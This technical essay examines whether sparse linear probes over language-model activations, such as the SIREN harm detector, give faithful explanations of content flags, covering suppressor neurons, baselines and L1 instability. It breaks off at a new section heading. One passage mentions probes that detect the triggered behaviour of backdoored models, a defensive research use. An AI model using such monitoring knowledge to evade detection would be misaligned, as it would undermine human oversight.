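# Whether sparse probe weights give faithful explanations of why content was flagged

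## How does a sparse probe flag a text, and what could its weights explain?

A sparse probe is a small classifier that uses a few of a large language model's internal values to classify a text as harmful or not. Companies that run chatbots need to classify many texts, because users submit harmful requests and models sometimes produce harmful answers. A flag is a detector's decision that a text is harmful, and it may block a message, end a conversation or send the text to a human reviewer. Reviewers and people whose messages are blocked will often want a reason. A sparse probe has a short list of weights, one for each internal value it uses. The largest weights might supply that reason, depending on what the weights measure and what the reason is supposed to explain.

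The more common kind of detector is a guard model, a language model that developers fine-tune to read a text and write a verdict such as "unsafe". This requires running a second model, whereas a probe reuses computation that the deployed model already performs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe as a lightweight classifier that reads the target model's internal activations during generation. The same paper names hurdles to wider use. A monitor has to catch nearly all harmful content while raising few false alarms, since a service that blocks too many conversations becomes unusable. Checking every token is also practical only if engineers build the probe into the software that runs the model.

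*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that researchers first used probes to diagnose what information a linear classifier could recover from a frozen model, and where in the model it could do so. Only later did probes become monitors for high-stakes or deceptive conversations. Because of the earlier diagnostic use, people still tend to treat a probe's weights as findings about the language model, which causes much of the trouble with using weights as explanations.

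### Neurons and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the feedforward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so the vector is a running total to which every layer contributes. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write it for layer $\ell$ as

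$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention block has added its update and MLP stands for the feedforward block.

In this literature, "neuron" can mean either a feedforward unit or a single coordinate of the residual stream. The feedforward block expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately (for example, one that turns negative numbers into zero), and then compresses the list back to the original length. Each entry in the long list is a feedforward unit. In either sense, a neuron's activation is the number it takes on a given text.

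The nonlinear function acts on each feedforward unit separately, so each unit has a distinct role in the computation. Barez and colleagues say that such a space has a privileged basis, which matters to anyone trying to attach a meaning to a neuron. No operation singles out the coordinates of the residual stream in this way. In principle, an engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get the same outputs, even though every coordinate would have changed. A concept may therefore lie along a direction that mixes many coordinates instead of matching a single one. For this reason, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study of sparse probes, concentrated on feedforward units.

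However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that individual residual coordinates do stand out in practice in trained models. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate that stands out for this reason need not represent anything a person would recognize.

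### The probe and its penalty

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j a_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, $b$ is the bias, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The product $w_j a_j$ is the neuron's contribution to the score of that one text. Suppose a probe has a bias of −1 and three neurons with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and a text produces activations of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The contributions are 2.4, −0.3 and 0.2. Adding the bias gives a total of 1.3 and a probability of about 0.79, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the probe flags the text. Without the first neuron, the total would have been −1.1 and the probability about 0.25, so in this small case it is fair to say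 that the first neuron produced the flag.

Training chooses the weights. The developer collects $N$ texts with labels $y_i$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), records the activations, and looks for the weights and bias that minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(y_i, p_i) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The first term, the cross-entropy loss, measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels. The loss is $-\log p_i$ for a harmful text and $-\log(1-p_i)$ for a harmless one. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the weights' absolute values multiplied by $\lambda$, which the developer sets.

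This penalty produces weights of exactly zero. Suppose a neuron's weight is zero and we move it by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. The penalty rises by $\lambda\varepsilon$, and the fit to the labels improves by roughly $g\varepsilon$, where $g$ is the steepness of the loss in that direction. If $g$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the penalty rises by more than the fit improves, so the weight stays at zero. A penalty on the square of the weight rises by only $\lambda\varepsilon^2$, which is less than $g\varepsilon$ for small enough $\varepsilon$, so nearly every neuron ends up with a small nonzero weight.

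For this loss, the steepness $g$ is the absolute value of the average, over the training texts, of the probe's current error times the neuron's activation. A neuron therefore gets a nonzero weight only if its activation tracks errors that the other neurons have left uncorrected. A neuron that closely follows the harm labels can get a weight of zero because another neuron already provides the same information. If two neurons are near-duplicates, chance features of the training data may determine which one keeps a nonzero weight.

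One way to pick a small set of neurons is to rank them by the size of their L1 weights. Gurnee and colleagues list others, such as using the difference between a neuron's average activation on positive and on negative examples. They note that finding the best set of $k$ neurons is a combinatorial problem with no known fast solution in general. After choosing the neurons by any of these methods, they trained a new probe on those neurons alone. The new probe makes its decisions with its own weights, and any weights used to choose the neurons have no further role.

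### SIREN, step by step

SIREN is a well-documented harm detector of this family. Jiao, Liu and colleagues presented it in *LLM Safety From Within* at the July 2026 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It does not change the underlying language model, and it works in five steps.

The language model first processes the text, and SIREN records the activations at every layer. Jiao and colleagues considered both kinds of neuron, residual coordinates and feedforward units. Since texts differ in length, SIREN averages each neuron's activation over all tokens (mean pooling). This gives one number per neuron per text but discards where the neuron was active. A high average may come from a strong response to one alarming phrase or a mild response throughout. Gurnee and colleagues had already noted that a probe on pooled activations cannot distinguish a neuron for French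 nouns from a neuron for French verbs.

Jiao and colleagues then trained one L1 probe per layer to predict from the pooled activations whether a text is harmful. (They write the probe as a softmax over two classes, which is equivalent to a sigmoid of the difference between the two class scores.) The training texts come from seven public safety datasets with a total of 236,528 examples. Several of these datasets sort harm into categories, which they merged into a single label, harmful or safe.

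In the third step, SIREN selects neurons within each layer. It takes the absolute values of the weights, divides each by their sum to get the neuron's share, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked neurons whose shares together pass a threshold $\eta$. If five neurons have weights of 0.9, −0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and −0.05, their shares are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025. A threshold of 0.6 keeps the first two, and a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three. Taking absolute values discards the signs, so the neuron with a weight of −0.6 is selected by the same rule as the others, even though it pulled the layer's score toward "safe" whenever its activation was positive. Jiao and colleagues call the selected neurons "safety neurons". The name can mislead because elsewhere in the field it means neurons whose removal noticeably changes how the language model responds to harmful queries, and SIREN selects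 neurons without removing any.

In the fourth step SIREN weights the layers. If $f_\ell$ is the score that the probe of layer $\ell$ achieved on validation data, every selected neuron in that layer has its pooled activation multiplied by

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{f_\ell - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}.$$

The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst a weight of 0, so the worst layer's selected neurons have no influence on any flag, however large their probe weights were.

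Finally, SIREN concatenates the scaled activations from all layers and passes them to a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with two or three hidden layers, which outputs the harm score.

This method works well as a detector. Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same language models, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and safe classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of harmful texts that are flagged).

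| Underlying language model | SIREN, average F1 | Guard model, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN did better on average, but on Qwen3-4B the guard model beat it on two of the seven benchmarks, ToxicChat (84.9 against 83.5) and WildGuard (90.6 against 88.3). SIREN had also trained on the training portions of all seven, which probably gave it some advantage over guard models whose developers had used their own definitions of harm. That cannot be the whole explanation for its results, since SIREN also beat the guard models on Think, a benchmark of reasoning traces that it had not seen in training. On Qwen3-4B, SIREN has 14 million trainable parameters, and by the paper's estimate it needs about a quarter of the computation of a guard model.

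For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 32,706 neurons across all layers, a threshold of 0.6 selects 571 neurons (1.75%) and gives an average F1 of 84.0, while a threshold of 0.9 selects 4,214 (12.9%) and gives 85.8. The total of 32,706 is very close to 16 layers times 2,048 coordinates, the dimensions of this model's residual stream, so these neurons are almost certainly residual coordinates, the kind for which theory gives the least reason to expect individual meaning. An appendix to the paper reports that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 select roughly 10 to 50% of neurons per layer, much more than the 1.75 to 12.9% found here, though other language models or the feedforward setting may account for the difference.

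The small selection shows that a few neurons are enough for good detection, which is a weaker claim than Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that safety-relevant information is concentrated in few neurons. In *SPIN*, an earlier paper from the same group, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) classified film reviews as positive or negative from the neurons of GPT2-XL. With one selected neuron per layer, the classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, against 69.9% with one random neuron per layer, so the selection does find useful neurons. But with 100 neurons per layer, it reached 94.6% with selected neurons and 91.0% with random ones. A classifier that read enough neurons could therefore find information about sentiment almost anywhere in the model. If the same holds for harm, the selected neurons are a convenient sample of the many that carry the information, and their selection does not show that the information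 is concentrated in them.

### Weights that select and weights that decide

SIREN's developers used the probe weights to choose which neurons feed the final network when they built the detector. The final network then computes the score with millions of its own weights. The largest probe weights therefore explain why the developers chose certain neurons, not why SIREN flagged a particular message.

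Reading the final network's weights instead of the probe's does not fix this problem, because the network is nonlinear. In a linear probe, a neuron's contribution is its weight times its activation, whatever the other neurons do. Suppose a hidden unit in the final network computes $\max(0, A + B - 1)$ from two neurons $A$ and $B$. When $B$ is 0.1, raising $A$ from 0.8 to 0.9 leaves the unit's output at zero. When $B$ is 0.9, the same change raises the output from 0.7 to 0.8, so no fixed number describes how much $A$ matters. Jiao and colleagues reasonably chose a nonlinear network because features joined from many layers need not combine linearly, even if each layer represents harm in a roughly linear way, and because the network can absorb redundancy among those features. In SPIN, the same group had kept a linear final classifier partly to "ensure interpretability", while acknowledging that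 a more sophisticated one could improve accuracy.

On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probe reached an average F1 of around 79, while the full SIREN detector reached 86.7. Classifiers with such different scores must disagree on some texts. On those texts, a layer probe's weights would explain a verdict different from the detector's.

SIREN offers another kind of explanation, a harm score for each token. To get it, Jiao and colleagues skip the pooling step and run the same final network on each token's activations separately. They argue that this is natural because the detector already works on an average of token-level signals. The network's input is such an average, but the network is nonlinear, so its output for the average generally differs from the average of its outputs for the individual tokens. The token scores therefore need not add up to the text's score. They may still help locate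 the offending passage, but someone would have to check that separately.

A complete account of a flag would also be too long to read. Even at the lower threshold, it would have 571 entries for Llama-3.2-1B, about 36 per layer, each consisting of a layer number, a coordinate number and an activation. A list of the top five or ten would be readable, but it would leave out the rest of the computation, and its entries would still have no names. Naming them is risky because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

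A strictly linear sparse probe that uses only a few neurons avoids most of these difficulties, which makes it more interesting to ask what its weights explain.

### Three things a reason might explain

Suppose a user posts a message telling a named neighbor that their house will burn down tonight, and a sparse probe flags it. A moderation team could give any of three reasons for the flag. It could say that the score passed the cutoff mainly because two neurons in layer 9 were highly active. It could say that the language model itself classifies the message as a threat, partly by using these neurons. Or it could say that the message breaks the rule against threats because it announces violence against an identifiable person.

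All three statements could be true at once, but they explain different things. A reader who sees "top neurons" next to the word "threat" on a screen may take them as one explanation. The statement about layer 9 explains the detector's score. The statement about the language model explains the model's own harm judgment, meaning its assessment of whether the text is harmful, as shown by its behavior, such as refusing to help or answering a direct question about the text. The statement about the rule explains why the text breaks a policy, and it would be true even if no detector existed.

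*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. A moderator deciding an appeal is in a similar position, with lower stakes.

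Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations can make sense to reviewers and help them work better without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The users' improvement shows only that plausible explanations tend to accompany correct answers. The argument seems right, and it means that studies with reviewers cannot replace studies of mechanism, or vice versa.

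Jacovi and Goldberg are equally wary of the claim that some models are interpretable by design. Many researchers once believed this about attention weights, until later experiments cast doubt on whether those weights reflected the reasons for a model's output. A linear probe has a stronger claim to interpretability than attention does, but that claim still has to be tested. Because any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that none will be perfectly faithful, and they propose assessing how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

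What would count as evidence depends on which of the three reasons is on offer.

For a linear probe, the basic check is to add the contributions and the bias, apply the sigmoid, and compare the result with the published score. For SIREN, the check has to be an experiment on the final network, which involves changing the inputs cited in the explanation, running the network again and comparing the scores. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two such tests from the literature. One measures how far the decision moves when the explanation's top-ranked features are removed, and the other measures how much of the decision survives when only those features remain. Barez and colleagues propose a related measure, the correlation across many texts between the importance a method assigns to a component and the measured effect of intervening on it. These checks test only whether an explanation is faithful to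 the detector. An explanation can pass them even if the probe responds to something other than harm, such as a topic or tone that often accompanied harm in its training data.

**The model's own harm judgment.** This claim needs different evidence, because a probe shows only that information is present in the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that a representation can contain information that no later part of the model uses, so high probe accuracy does not establish that the model relies on what the probe detects. SIREN's training does not provide the missing evidence, because its labels come from the datasets rather than from what the language model says or does about a text. Jiao and colleagues speculate that general-purpose models contain universal concepts of harmfulness, because SIREN balances precision and recall more evenly across benchmarks than guard models do. But training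 on all seven benchmarks would produce much the same balance, so this observation only weakly supports their hypothesis.

The usual way to test whether a language model uses the selected neurons is to ablate them, which means setting each one to zero or to its average value. If this changed the model's refusals or its answers about harm, and ablating an equal number of random neurons did not, that would be good evidence that the model uses the selected neurons. Barez and colleagues also ask whether the neurons are sufficient for the behavior when the rest of the model receives neutral values, and whether ablation affects only that behavior or damages others too. If ablation changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because a model may hold the same information in several places and still work without one of them.

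A probe can still be a good detector. Barez and colleagues cite probes that achieve an AUROC above 99% at detecting the triggered behavior of models with hidden backdoors. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 50%.) Detection only requires that the information be present in the model's activations. The further evidence is needed when someone presents the probe's weights as an account of the language model's own assessment.

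An explanation of why a text breaks a policy has to name a rule and point to what in the text violates it, and people judge the explanation by reading the text and the rule. Neurons could supply such an explanation only if each corresponded reliably to something the policy mentions, such as a threat, a target or an instruction for making a weapon. Evidence for that would include labeled examples for each rule, a check that the neuron separates texts that break the rule from harmless texts on the same subject, and trials in which reviewers who see the explanation find more errors than reviewers who do not. SIREN's single harmful-or-safe label makes this harder. Jiao and colleagues list finer categories as future work and expect the framework to support them. SIREN currently gives the message to the neighbor and a recipe for nerve gas the same label, and its training did not require the weights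 to distinguish them.

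## Do the weights show which neurons decided a flag?

For a purely linear probe, the contributions and the bias add up exactly to the score that enters the sigmoid, so a complete list of them accounts for the whole score. They don't add up to the probability, because the sigmoid is curved. A contribution of 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if everything else adds up to 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 if everything else adds up to 3.

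This exactness is the best argument for using sparse linear probes as explanations. It applies to contributions, though, and not to weights alone.

### Weights, contributions and baselines

A weight measures how much the score rises when a neuron's activation rises by one unit, but a one-unit change can be large for one neuron and negligible for another. If an engineer multiplied a neuron's activations by 100 and divided its weight by 100, every score would stay the same, but the neuron would rank much lower by weight. *VARSHAP* (2025), a paper on feature attribution (dividing a model's output among its inputs), measures an input's importance in a linear model as its squared weight times its variance, provided the inputs vary independently. A weight of 0.1 on a neuron with a standard deviation of 50 therefore matters more than a weight of 2 on a neuron with a standard deviation of 0.5.

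The scale of a neuron's activations affects both whether a sparse probe keeps the neuron and where the neuron ranks by weight size. A neuron with large activations needs only a small weight, which incurs a small L1 penalty, so it is more likely to keep a nonzero weight. That small weight then puts it near the bottom of the ranking. Jiao and colleagues rank neurons this way in SIREN, arguing that under L1 regularization a larger weight means higher relevance to harm detection. That inference requires activations of similar scale, which a developer can get by dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before training. SIREN's training objective, as written, does not include this step. *ADTGuard* (2026), a paper on monitoring text while a model generates it, also ranks neurons by absolute weight when it rebuilds SIREN for comparison.

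Unlike its weight alone, a neuron's contribution (its weight times its activation) stays the same when the neuron is rescaled and the weight is adjusted to match. But the contribution depends on where zero lies on the activation scale. Adding 10 to all of a neuron's activations and lowering the probe's bias to compensate leaves the probe's output the same but changes the neuron's contribution. To remove this dependence, we have to choose a baseline activation for each neuron and multiply the weight by the difference between the activation and that baseline.

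The choice of baseline can change which neuron contributes most. The earlier probe has a bias of −1, weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and activations of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Measured from zero, the contributions are 2.4, −0.3 and 0.2, so the first neuron seems to have produced the flag. If the neurons' average activations on the training texts are 1.1, 0.3 and −1.6, the contributions measured from those averages are 0.2, 0 and 1.0, and the third neuron contributes most. Both lists are exact. The first adds up to the score minus the bias, and the second adds up to the difference between this text's score and the average score. Setting the first neuron to its average instead of to zero lowers the score only from 1.3 to 1.1, and the probe still flags the text.

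Zero is a natural baseline for a feedforward unit whose nonlinear function turns negative numbers into zero, because zero means the unit is inactive, but a residual coordinate has no such point. Theory also doesn't settle whether to use the bare weight or the weight times the input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives both as attributions for a linear model from the same general result.

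### A neuron that cancels another neuron

A harder problem remains even with a sensible baseline. Suppose a probe reads two neurons. Neuron 1 responds to threats, but also to the vocabulary of sports reports, in which teams attack, shoot and destroy each other. Neuron 2 responds only to sports vocabulary. If $s$ is the amount of harm in a text and $d$ the amount of sports vocabulary, the activations are

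$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best weights are 1 and −1, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$, the quantity the probe should measure. Let the bias be zero and the cutoff 1.

| Text | $s$ | $d$ | Contribution of neuron 1 | Contribution of neuron 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain threat | 2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Threat inside a match report | 2 | 3 | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| Harmless match report | 0 | 3 | +3 | −3 | 0 |

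The two threats are equally harmful and get equal scores, but their contributions differ. Someone who read the contributions as evidence would wrongly conclude that the match report contained more than twice as much evidence of harm as the plain threat, and that evidence of harmlessness partly offset it. Neuron 2 carries no information about harm, so a probe that read only neuron 2 would do no better than chance.

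Statisticians call a feature like neuron 2 a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the label but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that older definitions of the term partly contradict one another, and proposes a causal one. In the example, both harm and sports vocabulary raise neuron 1. If neuron 1 is high, learning that the text is full of sports vocabulary makes harm less likely, although sports vocabulary alone doesn't predict whether the text is harmful.

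An L1 penalty does not screen out such neurons. Once neuron 1 is in the probe, the remaining errors come from sports vocabulary, which neuron 2 measures.

The two-neuron example follows one in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), where the signal is brain activity and the distractor is a heartbeat. The paper also gives a case in which the suppressor, channel 2, gets twice the weight of channel 1. The best linear combination of the two channels correlates with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. SIREN's selection rule with a threshold of 0.6 would keep channel 2 here and discard channel 1, the only channel that carries the signal. Rescaling both channels to the same variance would give channel 1 the larger weight, about 1.8, but channel 2 would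 still have a substantial weight of about 0.8.

### From weights to an activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues also proposed a remedy. A probe computes a score from activations. They turn this around and ask how each activation varies with the score. Let $z$ be the probe's score, with $z$ and the activations measured from their averages, and write the activations as

$$x = q\,z + \varepsilon,$$

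where $\varepsilon$ is everything in the activations that is uncorrelated with the score. The vector $q$ is the activation pattern. To find it, take the covariance of both sides with $z$. The $\varepsilon$ term disappears, which leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = q\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$. Since $z$ is the weighted sum $w^\top x$, its covariance with the activations is $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. So

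$$q = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}.$$

In the example, let $s$ and $d$ be independent with variance 1. Then neuron 1 has variance 2, neuron 2 has variance 1, their covariance is 1, and the score, which equals $s$, has variance 1. This gives

$$q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pattern gives neuron 1 all the credit and neuron 2 none.

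Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where the distractor was six times as large as the signal. They measured how well each model's weights and activation patterns correlated with the signal's true distribution over the channels. The weights of an L1-penalized logistic regression, the same kind of model as a sparse probe, reached 0.65. Weights with a squared penalty reached 0.76, and weights with no penalty reached 0.44. The activation patterns computed from these models reached 0.96 to 0.99. The L1 weights were sparse but included large values in a corner where only the distractor was present.

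The pattern depends on the data as well as the probe. Suppose that in another dataset threats are rarer in sports reports, so that $s$ and $d$ have a correlation of −0.3. The best weights are still 1 and −1, but the pattern becomes 0.7 and −0.3, and neuron 2 now carries some evidence that a text is harmless. Because the weights are the same in both datasets, nobody could tell from them whether neuron 2 carries such evidence.

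However, the pattern has a serious defect as an explanation of the probe, because it can include neurons the probe doesn't use. If neuron 3 duplicates neuron 1 but has a weight of zero because of the L1 penalty, its covariance with the score is still the same as neuron 1's. Its pattern entry is therefore also 1, even though it has no effect on the score. The pattern also reflects the probe's errors. Haufe and colleagues warn that if a model extracts the signal badly, channels that contain only noise will show up in the pattern, and they advise checking accuracy before interpreting the pattern.

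### What a reviewer is asking

The dispute over weights is partly about how often they mislead. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) partly defended them in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in a resting patient's brain, added an artificial signal to some channels in about half the trials, and trained linear classifiers to tell the two kinds of trial apart. Channels without the signal ranked high only when the signal was weak, and they rarely reached the top ten. A classifier that favored few channels made fewer such errors. But the experiment did not vary the correlations between channels, which create suppressors, so the result is reassuring only for data with similar noise.

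A developer who has kept the training activations can easily measure how common suppressors are among the neurons of a harm probe. They can compute the pattern with one matrix multiplication, then look for selected neurons with large weights but pattern entries near zero.

Another, more basic defense of weights is that the score does depend on neuron 2. With neuron 2 set to zero, the harmless match report scores 3, well above the cutoff and higher than the plain threat. The contributions of +5 and −3 are therefore faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because they show what produced the score. I think both this defense and the critics' complaint are correct, because they address different questions. An engineer deciding which neurons the detector can do without needs to know that neuron 2 matters, and the pattern would wrongly suggest dropping it. Someone asking which neurons carry evidence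 of harm needs to know that neuron 2 carries none, which the contributions obscure.

A reviewer is usually asking about evidence. They want to know what in the message the detector treated as harmful, so that they can judge whether the flag was right. A contribution of −3 beside the words "sports vocabulary" would wrongly suggest that the setting made the threat less serious. If the user had written the same threat without the sports vocabulary, both neurons would have changed together and the score would still have been 2, as it is for the plain threat. Only an intervention inside the detector can change neuron 2 alone, and a reviewer has no reason to care about that.

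A better baseline can serve both purposes. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out that weight times activation mixes the signal's contribution with the distractor's. In the threatening match report, the signal contributes +2 and 0, and the distractor contributes +3 and −3, which cancel. They also show that for one family of attribution methods, choosing a baseline amounts to estimating the distractor. In our example, the right baseline is the harmless match report, with activations of 3 and 3. Measured from that baseline, the contributions to the threatening report are +2 and 0, which add up exactly to the difference between the two scores and give neuron 2 no credit. It is hard, though, to find a harmless text that matches the flagged one in everything but the harm.

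Their own method, PatternAttribution, estimates the distractor from data instead. For a linear probe, it multiplies each neuron's weight by its pattern entry and by the score, which again gives +2 and 0. But each neuron's share of the total is the same for every text, so the method can describe what the probe generally responds to but cannot explain what distinguishes one flag from another.

The same confusion can affect judgments about fairness. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may use the attribute to predict performance or to remove the attribute's influence from another feature. In moderation, a large weight on a neuron that responds to a dialect could likewise mean that the probe penalizes the dialect or that it offsets a penalty introduced by another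 neuron. *Feature salience* (2026) also concludes that attributions alone cannot distinguish such a correction from reliance on a misleading shortcut in image classifiers.

### What common attribution methods do

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that most popular methods more sophisticated than reading off weights do not solve the problem either. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) They considered two features with correlated noise, only one of which differs between the classes. They derived the best possible classifier, which is linear, and then derived the explanation each method would give of it.

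| Method | How it scores a feature of a linear classifier | Gives credit to the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The weight | Yes |
| LIME | The weight in a simple linear imitation of the model, fitted around one input | Yes |
| Ablation | The rise in error when the weight becomes zero | Yes |
| Permutation importance | The rise in error after shuffling the feature's values across examples | Yes |
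| SHAP | The weight times the distance from the feature's average | Yes |
| Counterfactuals | The smallest change in the input that would reverse the decision | Yes |
| Activation pattern | The covariance with the score | No |
| FIRM | How much the expected score varies with the feature's value | No |

Wilming and colleagues attribute the successes to these methods' use of correlations in the training data, whereas methods that use only the model cannot determine which features cancel each other. That cannot be the full explanation, since a version of SHAP that accounts for the correlations still assigns importance to the suppressor.

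Removing a suppressor reduces accuracy, so an explanation that ranks a suppressor first will pass the usual faithfulness test, which removes the top-ranked features and checks whether accuracy falls. The test correctly shows that the detector relies on those neurons, but passing it is no evidence that they have anything to do with harm.

These proofs define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and a defender of weights may reject that definition. They also assume that the suppressor has no association with the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors will often carry a little of the signal, and that it is then unclear how much importance a correct method should assign them.

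### Detectors with a nonlinear final stage

SIREN passes its selected neurons through a multilayer perceptron, so it has no single set of weights to convert into a pattern. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes a method called PatternLocal for such cases. Like LIME, it first fits a linear approximation of the model around the input. It then computes how each feature covaries with the approximation's output across real training examples, giving more weight to those near the input. It uses this output instead of the true label because covariance with the label would explain the task, not the model.

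Their example has three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and a label that depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. At an input with $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the local weights are 1, 2 and 1, so a method like LIME gives the suppressor $x_3$ as much credit as $x_1$. PatternLocal gives $x_3$ zero. However, the proof assumes that the covariances near the input match those of the whole dataset. In a very small neighborhood the features vary almost independently, and PatternLocal's result moves back toward the local weights. Shrinking the neighborhood to fit the individual case more closely therefore weakens the protection against suppressors.

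Gjølbye and colleagues found that PatternLocal clearly outperformed established attribution methods on nonlinear tasks using synthetic images with known answers. However, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better on one task, which had shifted and rotated shapes against correlated noise. PatternLocal also located artificial lesions in brain scans better than LIME.

Some of the obstacles Gjølbye and colleagues list are less serious for SIREN. One is that the same position in two user-generated images need not show the same thing, whereas a given neuron is the same neuron in every text. The size of the problem is also comparable. Their images had 4,096 pixels and their training set had 36,000 images, while SIREN reads at most a few thousand neurons of Llama-3.2-1B and has far more training texts. Tuning is the greater obstacle, because they chose the settings for every method that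 brought its explanations closest to the known correct answer on validation images. No such answers exist for the neurons behind a harm flag, so a moderation team would first have to build test cases in which it knew which neurons carried the signal and which only cancelled noise.

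## Would a second training run select the same neurons?

Contributions and activation patterns both describe one trained probe. A moderation team will probably retrain its probe from time to time, with new examples or a revised policy, and the new probe may keep different neurons. If so, reviewers will see different reasons even for content that both probes flag.

### Why L1 selection is arbitrary among similar neurons

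The lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, has the same problem. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, point out that when several variables are highly correlated, the lasso tends to keep only one of them, and which one is arbitrary.

The extreme case is two neurons with identical activations on every text. Suppose their weights in the best probe add up to 0.8. The probe's scores depend only on that sum, so every split fits the labels equally well. The L1 penalty is also the same for every split, since 0.8 + 0, 0.4 + 0.4 and 0.1 + 0.7 all equal 0.8. The squared penalty is 0.64 if one neuron has all the weight but 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 if the two share it equally. A squared penalty therefore has a single best solution, which uses both neurons, while an L1 penalty has infinitely many, including two that use only one neuron. Zou and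 Hastie prove this result for identical variables in general.

Real neurons are rarely identical, so an L1 probe usually has one best solution, but sampling noise can decide which neuron it selects. If the penalty starts strong enough to keep every weight at zero and is slowly weakened, the first neuron to get a nonzero weight is the one whose activation has the largest covariance with the labels in the training sample. Suppose neurons A and B both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.95, and that across all the texts users might write, A's covariance with harm is 0.300 and B's is 0.299. In a sample of 2,000 texts, half of them harmful, the difference between the two covariances has a standard error of about 0.0035, more than three times the true difference. B would have the larger covariance in about two samples out of five. Once B is in the probe, A can reduce the remaining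 error only slightly. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) shows that the lasso is then very unlikely to add a second member of a highly correlated group until it has added the other useful features.

With 200,000 texts, the standard error falls to about 0.00035, and A would almost always rank ahead of B. SIREN was trained on even more texts, so this kind of noise should affect it little. But a larger sample does not help when the source of the texts changes. A new mix of harassment and drug questions could put B ahead of A permanently.

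### Five tests of "hallucination neurons"

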